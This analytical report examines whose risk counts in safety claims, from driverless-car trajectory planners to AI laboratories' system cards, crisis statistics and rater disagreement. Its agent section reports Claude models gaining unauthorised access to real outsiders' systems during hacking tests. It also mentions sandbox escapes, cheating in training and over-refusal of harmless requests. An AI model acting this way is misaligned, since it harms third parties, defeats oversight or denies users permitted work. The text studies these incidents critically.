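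Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of perspective in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers in Dilemma Situations From Different Perspectives*. In some situations, participants who saw the scene as a pedestrian preferred that the car spare them and endanger its occupants. They didn't show the same preference for saving themselves when that would endanger other pedestrians.

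The best-known military survey also included respondents from only one side. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story about a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The United States could either continue its invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers were expected to die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill.

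| Alternative to the invasion | Iranian civilians killed | Civilians killed per American soldier saved | Preferred the bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 5 | 67% |
| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 5 | 56% |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | 100 | 48% |

Support fell by only about eight percentage points when the death toll from the nuclear strike rose twentyfold. The ratios in the table are somewhat too high, because an invasion would also kill Iranian civilians. Some respondents may also have mainly wanted to end the war. Even so, nearly half preferred an option that far exceeded Luban's limit of one. The survey is good evidence of what Americans might support, but it can't be used to set fair weights for both sides, because no Iranian civilians took part.

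Later studies suggest that such answers depend partly on how the survey is designed, and that people in other countries give similar ones. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the experiment with changed questions. They concluded that Americans do strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that a survey's design affects how much this belief shows in the answers. In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) used related scenarios in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found considerable support for such strikes in all four countries.

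People asked to weigh their own group's risk against others' don't always favor themselves. Luban asked four American officers who taught ethics at the West Point military academy about calling in heavy fire to protect troops. All four thought soldiers must accept some risk, and two said that soldiers' lives should count for no more than civilians'. Luban acknowledges that four philosophically trained officers are unrepresentative, but their answers are a reason to ask soldiers instead of assuming that they will always put themselves first.

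### How the weights enter a car's software

A driverless car's *trajectory planner* is the software that chooses its path for the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one that explicitly weighs the risks to different road users. It generates many possible paths, estimates everybody's risk on each, and chooses the path with the best score.

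As in the Google patent, each risk is a probability times a harm. A neural network predicts where other people will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability of a collision at each moment. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road users *A* and *B*, with masses *m*, the change in *A*'s speed is

Δ*v* = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × their relative speed

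In the earlier example of a car hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car barely slows, but the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h. The planner converts this change into a probability of serious injury, using American crash records and separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. It sets each person's risk to the highest value of probability times harm along the path.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and sex out of their formula for harm so that the car doesn't value one person above another. As a result, the planner will underestimate the risk to older pedestrians, who are more likely to be seriously injured at the same speed. The formula also has no term for the number of people in a vehicle, so a full bus appears to count as one road user.

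Leaving aside an adjustment for responsibility, the cost of the risks on a path is

*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M*

Here *B* is the total risk divided by the number of road users, *E* is the average difference in risk between every pair of them, and *M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1. The weights *w* determine how much each term matters. In normal driving, the planner also penalizes discomfort and lost time.

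The example with the truck fits this formula if each person has a 1% chance of a collision on either path.

| | Hold the lane | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1% × 0.4 = 0.004 |
| Pedestrian's risk | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 | 1% × 0.4 = 0.004 |
| *B*, average risk | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| *E*, difference in risk | 0.004 | 0 |
| *M*, greatest harm, with *γ* = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

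With weight only on *B*, the cost is 0.003 for holding the lane and 0.004 for moving over, so the car holds its lane. With equal weight on *B* and *E*, the costs are 0.007 and 0.004, so it moves over. The car moves over whenever *w*₂ is more than a quarter of *w*₁.

The power *γ* can matter as much as the weights. With *γ* at 1 and no weight on *E*, the car moves over if *w*₃ is slightly more than a hundredth of *w*₁, because harms are much larger numbers than risks. With *γ* at 10, *w*₃ has to be about 1.15 times *w*₁. A company could therefore truthfully say that it gives average risk and worst-case harm equal weight, while choosing a *γ* high enough to make the worst case almost irrelevant.

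The choice also depends on which road users are counted. Suppose the car detects eight people across the street who are in no danger on either path. *B* falls to 0.0006 for holding the lane and 0.0008 for moving over, while *E* becomes about 0.0012 and 0.0014. *E* is now lower for holding the lane because moving over leaves two people, rather than one, with much more risk than the eight bystanders. With equal weight on *B* and *E*, the car goes back to holding its lane, although neither the passenger's risk nor the pedestrian's has changed on either path.

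The adjustment for responsibility gives less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules or bring more danger to the road. For each person, it subtracts their risk multiplied by a responsibility score between 0 and 1 from the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner will never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. But in the formula as printed, *B* is an average and the adjustment is a sum. With two road users, *B* includes only half of each person's risk, so if one had a responsibility score of 0.6, the cost would fall as that person's risk rose, unless the other terms outweighed this effect. Dividing the adjustment by the number of road users would correct this.

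A separate limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*, rules out any path above a certain level of risk if a path below it exists. The car might then stay behind a cyclist, however much time overtaking would save. Geisslinger and colleagues don't specify the limit.

They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving equal weight to each principle they included. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians, cyclists and other road users to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car itself was only slightly higher.

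This shows that the weights can have the intended effect, but the test relied on the same risk estimates that the planner was built to reduce. Harm in the simulated crashes is a more independent check, and by that measure pedestrians and cyclists fared about equally well under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users didn't react to the car, and the test left out the adjustment for responsibility.

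Geisslinger and colleagues published their code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, so anyone can change the weights. A single setting switches between the ethical, selfish and standard versions. The researchers don't recommend particular weights. They want all road users to agree on them, but also suggest studying users' preferences and perhaps letting users choose. If "users" means the people inside the car, pedestrians would have no say in how much their own risk counts.

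## Judging an AI laboratory's claim that its model is safer

The companies that build chatbots also decide whose risk to weigh, mostly in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* sets out which dangers a laboratory tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. A *system card* reports the test results and safeguards for each new model. A card covers so many tests that a laboratory can nearly always find some way in which the new model is safer than the last, but the tests concern different people and their results don't always improve together.

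One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The filters blocked fewer harmless requests than the previous model's filters did at launch, which is good for users. Results on the standard tests for harmful behaviour were mixed. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", and that risk falls on everybody. So whether version 5.1 is safer than version 5 depends on whose risk is counted.

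### Five kinds of "safer"

| What has improved | Who would otherwise suffer | What a laboratory can count |
|---|---|---|
| Less help with mass-casualty crimes | The public | Test tasks on which the model helps to make a weapon |
| Less harm to the user | Users, especially those in distress | Answers that break the laboratory's rules for sensitive conversations |
| Less harm to people whom a user or an agent acts on | Victims of fraud or manipulation, owners of hacked computers | Harmful requests fulfilled, break-ins |
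| Fewer unauthorised actions against the operator | The laboratory or business running the model | Escapes from a test environment, cheating on tasks |
| Less legal or reputational exposure | The company and its investors | Lawsuits, fines, bad publicity |

(An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.)

Anthropic's September card rates the model CB-1, the level at which it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. That is below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic sells the model as Fable, which is open to anyone and has strict filters on biology and hacking, and as Mythos, which has looser filters and is available only to vetted customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes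 the same arrangement for the November version. The public's safety therefore depends on the vetting as well as on the model.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers risks to users, with tests of how ChatGPT answers people who may be delusional, manic or too attached to the chatbot. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. This is the risk that somebody uses a model to change other people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so the victims may never have chosen to use it.

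Much of Anthropic's November card for version 5.2 covers tests done on the operator's behalf. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has sections on cheating during training and on escapes from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep a model away from other computers. An escape mainly threatens the operator at first, but it also puts at risk the owner of any computer the model reaches next.

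System cards seldom devote a chapter to legal exposure, although investors have good reason to care about it. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Improving Claude's answers would not address that complaint, because it concerns what Anthropic is trying to build.

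### "More than 50 people" and "a single incident"

Laws and frameworks give catastrophes special treatment, so their definitions of catastrophe matter. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on developers of the most powerful models, has the most exact definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

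So 51 serious injuries meet the threshold even if nobody dies, but 50 deaths do not. The phrase "a single incident" applies to deaths as well as property damage, although it comes right after the property damage. This is because the sentence goes on to list what the model must have done in the incident, and that list has to cover deaths too.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as covering three categories: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the developer's control. The definition leaves out risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal activity. SB 53 sets a lower threshold for reporting loss of control, since a developer that loses control of a model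 must report the incident to the state if it causes even one death or injury.

The laboratories use different thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 200 people would far exceed California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 describe what an attacker could do with the model's help but don't specify a number of victims.

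Suppose a model helps somebody release a poison in a railway station, and 60 people die. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers this. It would not cover 60 deaths that followed from the same model encouraging 60 suicidal people in separate conversations, because each incident would involve only one death and encouraging suicide is not on the definition's list. A laboratory could therefore prevent all the deaths of the second kind, or double them, without changing its catastrophic risk under SB 53.

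There is a good reason to treat the station differently. A laboratory that is watching can notice a pattern after five deaths in separate conversations, correct the model and save the other 55 people. An attack on the station leaves no such chance to correct the model. A poison or a virus might also kill far more than 60 people. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 60 means 0.6 expected deaths, while the same chance of one that kills 100,000 means 1,000. OpenAI's 2025 framework reflects this thinking by reserving its strictest tracking for harm that is immediate or beyond repair.

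This argument justifies extra precautions against mass harm, but it doesn't justify leaving the 60 separate deaths out of a statement about safety. It also depends on somebody counting those deaths, since otherwise nobody would notice the first five. The conversations are less separate than they look, because a single bad update can affect them all, just as it can affect every taxi in a fleet.

A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 deals with three catastrophic dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A verdict of "low" in that report does not cover the risk to a user in distress, which Anthropic tests for separately in the system cards.

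### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives unusually detailed numbers on users in crisis. It reports that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem heavily attached to the chatbot.

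These small shares come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning each week. *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (TechBriefly, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The two groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. The figures also don't give a total for the year. The number of people with signs of suicidal planning over a year would be between 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, and 62 million, if they were different people each week.

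OpenAI calls the figures its best estimates and warns that small differences in method change them a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, or 0.05%, would account for a third of the 0.15%. The detector could also miss people who hide their intentions.

OpenAI's main safety claim was that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, had reduced undesired answers by 65 to 80%. The company supported this claim with three kinds of evidence.

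| | Fall in real conversations | Undesired answers in automated tests, before and after | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Previous GPT-5 | GPT-4o, an older model |

The 65 to 80% reduction in undesired answers is OpenAI's own estimate, and OpenAI also wrote the guidelines that an answer must fully comply with to avoid being counted as undesired. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 answers found a smaller improvement of 39 to 52%. They judged especially difficult conversations and used a different model as their baseline, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated. The two results can't be combined, so it would be wrong to report that "clinicians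 found up to 80% fewer bad answers."

The clinicians agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases, so about one judgement in four depended on who was judging. They belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and some members of that network wrote ideal answers for the company. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, which is fair if they did not help write the answers they were grading against.

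The automated tests can also exaggerate improvement because, according to the addendum, OpenAI built the new ones around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers. Two equally good models might each fail in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If testers keep only the conversations in which the old model failed, the new model will fail in about 10% of them and appear to have cut failures by 90%. The effect is smaller if the testers pick cases that are hard for every model. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, and its estimate from real conversations avoids the problem.

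All of this evidence comes from counting the model's answers rather than people who came to harm. A user can attempt suicide after a perfect reply or come to no harm after a terrible one. OpenAI can't easily track what happens to users after a conversation, so its choice to count answers is understandable, but the results don't show how many injuries or deaths the update prevented.

### Lower rates and more users

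Let *N* be the number of users, *s* the share of them in crisis, *q* the chance that a person in crisis gets a bad answer and *h* the chance that a bad answer leads to harm. The expected number of people harmed is

*N* × *s* × *q* × *h*

OpenAI published an estimate of *s* and a change in *q*, but *h* is unknown and *N* is growing. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, 50% more than in October 2025. If *s* hasn't changed, about 1.8 million of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. The table shows how the number of people harmed changes for different falls in *q*, with *s* and *h* fixed.

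| Fall in the rate of bad answers | Same number of users | 50% more users | Twice as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% fewer harmed | 70% fewer | 60% fewer |
| 65% | 65% fewer | 48% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 39% | 39% fewer | 9% fewer | 22% more |

The past year's growth in users would have cancelled only part of the safety gain by OpenAI's estimate, but most of it by the clinicians' lowest figure. At that lowest figure, doubling the number of users would leave more people harmed than before the update.

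Neither the rate nor the total measures how people would fare without a chatbot. Some people in crisis might otherwise have called a friend, and others would have had nobody to talk to. OpenAI believes ChatGPT can offer support and steer people towards help. That is plausible, but a fall in bad answers relative to an earlier model is not evidence for it.

Courts may address some of these questions before researchers do. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific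 protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

The states' allegations and the 65% improvement could both be true. OpenAI's 2025 figures give no separate result for children, and an improvement on August's model is little evidence of whether August's model was safe. "Industry-leading" is a comparison with other companies' chatbots, which may all be bad for a lonely thirteen-year-old. The allegation about violence also concerns people who never used ChatGPT, and the 2025 figures don't cover them.

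The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm, as the number of insurance claims is for road crashes. A harm leads to a lawsuit only if the family finds the conversation and can afford a lawyer, or if a state takes up the case. A company could also reduce its legal exposure by putting a clearer warning on the login page, without changing the model's answers.

### What refusals cost

A model that refuses dangerous requests protects outsiders, but users lose out whenever it refuses something harmless. Because dangerous requests are rare, the model can refuse many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology questions come from people who want to hurt somebody, and that a filter blocks 95% of those questions and 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

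If each mistake wastes ten minutes, users lose about 1,700 hours. That loss is justified if just one of the 95 requests would have led to an epidemic, but it would not be for a filter against petty insults. Some refusals also do more harm than wasting time, such as refusing to explain how stalking software works to a woman who suspects that her husband has installed it on her phone.

Laboratories therefore measure both kinds of error. Testers give the model harmful requests and count how often it complies, then give it harmless ones and count how often it refuses. XSTest, a public test that Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Neither score is enough alone, because a model can get a perfect score on the harmful requests by refusing everything, or on the harmless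 ones by refusing nothing.

Google reported in spring 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke its content rules more often than the model's predecessor, by 4.1 percentage points for text prompts and 9.6 for images. Google attributed this partly to false alarms in the test, but accepted that following instructions more closely also meant following some bad ones.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses. The filters cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. They also burden some harmless users more than others. A hospital's security team can apply for access to Mythos and avoid most of the blocking, but a student with no institution to vouch for her probably can't.

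A filter also protects the public only while it is on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and presumably few of them want to build a weapon, but Anthropic considered the gap serious enough to downgrade its February verdict. A claim about the filters' accuracy would not have reflected the gap, because accuracy is measured on the traffic that passes through a filter.

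### Marginal risk

A chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a school chemistry book makes nobody more dangerous. For this reason, laboratories often assess *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The idea is sound, and SB 53 uses a version of it by excluding risks from publicly accessible information. But it is hard to decide what "without it" means once other models exist.

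Suppose a laboratory compares each new model with the one before and would hold back any that raised the chance of a successful attack by more than 20%. Ten successive models that each raised the chance by 10% would all pass, but together they would multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Competing laboratories can produce the same cumulative increase without lowering their written standards, if each one releases a model on the grounds that a rival's is nearly as capable.

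A fixed baseline prevents the standard from slipping. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI considers whether an attacker could achieve the same result without advanced AI, and suggests the tools available in 2021 as a reference point. But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions limit how far the standard can slip, but they leave the judgement to OpenAI.

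The biology tests in Anthropic's November card contain both kinds of comparison. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on a project with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. As Mowshowitz quotes the card, graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

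Days of work saved is a good measure because its baseline, people working without the model, changes slowly. The number of days saved rose by nearly 80% between the two models. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below CB-2, but says of the overall pattern, "The frog continues to boil", and wants to know which result would have put a model over that threshold. Without a number fixed in advance, each new model can pass by seeming only modestly riskier than the last, although the danger to the people who would die in an attack depends on the total increase across models.

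### Agents that harm outsiders

Hacking tests have already harmed people who were neither users nor operators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the filters against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

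Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

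How rare such incidents are depends almost entirely on the denominator.

| Runs or transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| The 9.2 million that the search flagged for closer review | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| About 141,000 hacking tests with possible internet access, in an earlier search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
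| AISI's 43 runs | 9 | 1 in 5 |

Most of the 481 million transcripts can't be used to measure the risk to outsiders, because the model had no internet connection and so couldn't break into anyone's server. Including them in the first rate is like counting simulator miles in a crash rate. The last rate is too high to represent everyday use, because AISI was testing a hacking task with the filters off. A company deciding whether to give an agent internet access would need the rate for ordinary tasks with ordinary safeguards, counting only sessions in which the agent could reach somebody else's computer.

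The incidents also show that a test can transfer risk. AISI and Anthropic ran these tests to protect the public from a dangerous model, but the owners of the affected systems bore some of the risk without being asked.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic gave these incidents as its reason for raising its estimate of misalignment risk to "low". *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The estimate is about the risk of a catastrophe for the public at large, so harm to the owner of a hacked server counts only as a sign that something worse could happen.

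Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its verdict on eight claims. It claims, among other things, that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch most other kinds of misalignment before they caused a catastrophe. If a model were misaligned throughout, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent the worst outcomes. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models' limited ability to do covert harm and on the belief that such misalignment is absent.

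METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

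The reasons for judging a model safe determine how long that judgment holds. If the public is safe because Claude is well trained and closely watched, the next model may be safe too, but if it is because Claude isn't yet good enough at causing catastrophes, each improvement weakens the case for safety. A company could truthfully announce that outside experts agreed its risk was low, and readers would come away believing something that METR didn't say.

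METR has reached similarly split verdicts on another danger the report covers, that models might speed up AI research until humans lose track of it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. A few days later, Anthropic decided not to treat version 5.2 as having crossed the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz objects to.

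### Who can redact an outside review

Outside reviews of laboratories usually come with conditions, many of them set by the company under review. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes after its comments and did not change their conclusions. Their review was also fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

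Anthropic changed its terms that same month. It gave several METR staff access much like an employee's and gave up the right to veto their reports, but kept a right to require narrow redactions. In the first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. If faster progress is dangerous, the redactions may benefit the public as well as the company, but they also prevent anyone outside the two organizations from checking whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion.

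METR was at least able to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A review without such a statement deserves less trust, even if it is entirely favourable.

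### The model as a party

Some laboratories have begun to ask whether the model itself can be harmed. Anthropic's card for version 5.2 contains a *model welfare* assessment, which includes automated interviews with the model, and Mowshowitz found few surprises in it. If a model had experiences that mattered, it would be exposed to a great deal of risk, including from safety testing, and have hardly any say. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, objects to counting the model. He argued in an August 2025 essay that there is no evidence that today's models are conscious, and that work on their welfare is premature and dangerous because it encourages users' delusions and dependence. The danger he describes is to people, so someone could accept that part of his argument and still think it an open question whether models can be harmed. Interviews are weak evidence either way, since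 a model trained on human writing can describe suffering whether or not it suffers. Until there is a better test, a laboratory can report its welfare findings separately, so that gains and losses for the model aren't mixed into a figure that readers take to be about people.

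## Checking which users a model's safety score represents

OpenAI reported that bad answers to suicidal users fell by 65% on average, but gave no separate figure for children. Most safety scores for chatbots are also averages. Testers choose a set of prompts, collect the model's answers, and have people or another model label each answer as harmful or not. The score is usually the share of answers labeled harmful.

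Each step can favour some users. When English-speaking adults write the prompts, they will mostly test for harms they have thought of. Single-message tests can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. The labels depend on who assigns them, and when raters disagree, testers usually keep only the majority's answer.

### What a majority vote removes

Safety datasets typically have three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups of people. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many more ratings per conversation, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part of DICES contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. For the other, 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and ethnic groups, all rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers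 later excluded 19 of these raters for careless work. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any kind of harm counted as that rater judging the reply unsafe.

In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters kept in the analysis called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. With a typical panel of three, the label would depend heavily on who was on it. Three raters drawn from the Black group would label the conversation unsafe by majority vote about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three drawn from the White group.

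Homan and colleagues found that ethnicity and gender had a clear effect in combination, but not alone. The odds of an East Asian woman calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of a White man. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) found that White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among all raters.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that most demographic groups in the DICES dataset considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. If a dataset keeps only the majority label, people who use it to train or test a model can't recover those objections.

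A safety score also depends on whether an expert or a crowd labels the conversations. The majority of crowd raters in the DICES dataset disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the expert saw a problem in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd majority did in 4%. Scoring the chatbot by the crowd's vote instead of the expert's label would lower the share of its conversations rated unsafe by 26 percentage points, without any change to the chatbot.

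Experts also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental health problems. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person talking, and the third stressed the person's culture. The study shows that an average of expert ratings may describe a standard none of the experts holds, though three psychiatrists can't represent their whole profession.

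### When a model does the grading

Laboratories often use a *grading model* to label answers, because it is much cheaper than a large panel of people. Testers usually check it by measuring how often it agrees with human raters, but this can be misleading when most answers get the same label. Two graders who each call 90% of answers harmful at random will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* the share expected by chance, kappa is

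(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The grader in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, agreed with experts in 78 to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Graders agree more when they have clear rules. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a grading model checked replies against specific descriptions of bad behaviour. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between the model and the people, and 0.76 among the people.

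How consistently models grade safety also depends on the subject of the question. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six grading models in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. All six classed fewer than 10% of questions about violence and similar dangers as safe. For questions about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as finance, the share classed as safe ranged from 13% to 81% across the models. Harm to a user who loses savings to bad advice is therefore less likely to be counted reliably in a safety score than harm to a user who receives a violent threat.

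A grading model also reproduces some people's judgements better than others'. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models on how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. When not told whose view to take, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Telling them to judge as a member of a minority group tended to make their ratings less like that group's real ones. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that models given such instructions generally matched minority raters about as well as other raters. But Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model with and without the instruction, which is a better test of whether it helps. Neither result justifies replacing a group's own raters with a model imitating them.

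These problems affect comparisons between models less than they affect the scores themselves. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between pairs of automated graders was only 0.47 to 0.66 (kappa), yet their averages over many answers showed broadly the same trends. A laboratory that keeps the same grader can therefore often tell whether its model has improved overall, but it may not be able to tell whether the model has improved for a group whose complaints the grader tends to miss.

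### Languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues. The study found that prompts in *low-resource* languages, those with little text for training, were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as prompts in well-supported languages. The gap appeared even when users had no bad intentions.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats that test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026, ten languages and 81,900 answers. The gap had largely closed, and was within 1% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is progress, but if the 1% means percentage points, it can hide a large relative difference. For example, if 0.5% of answers were harmful in English and 1.4% in Bengali, the gap would be under one point, but a Bengali speaker would face nearly three times the risk.

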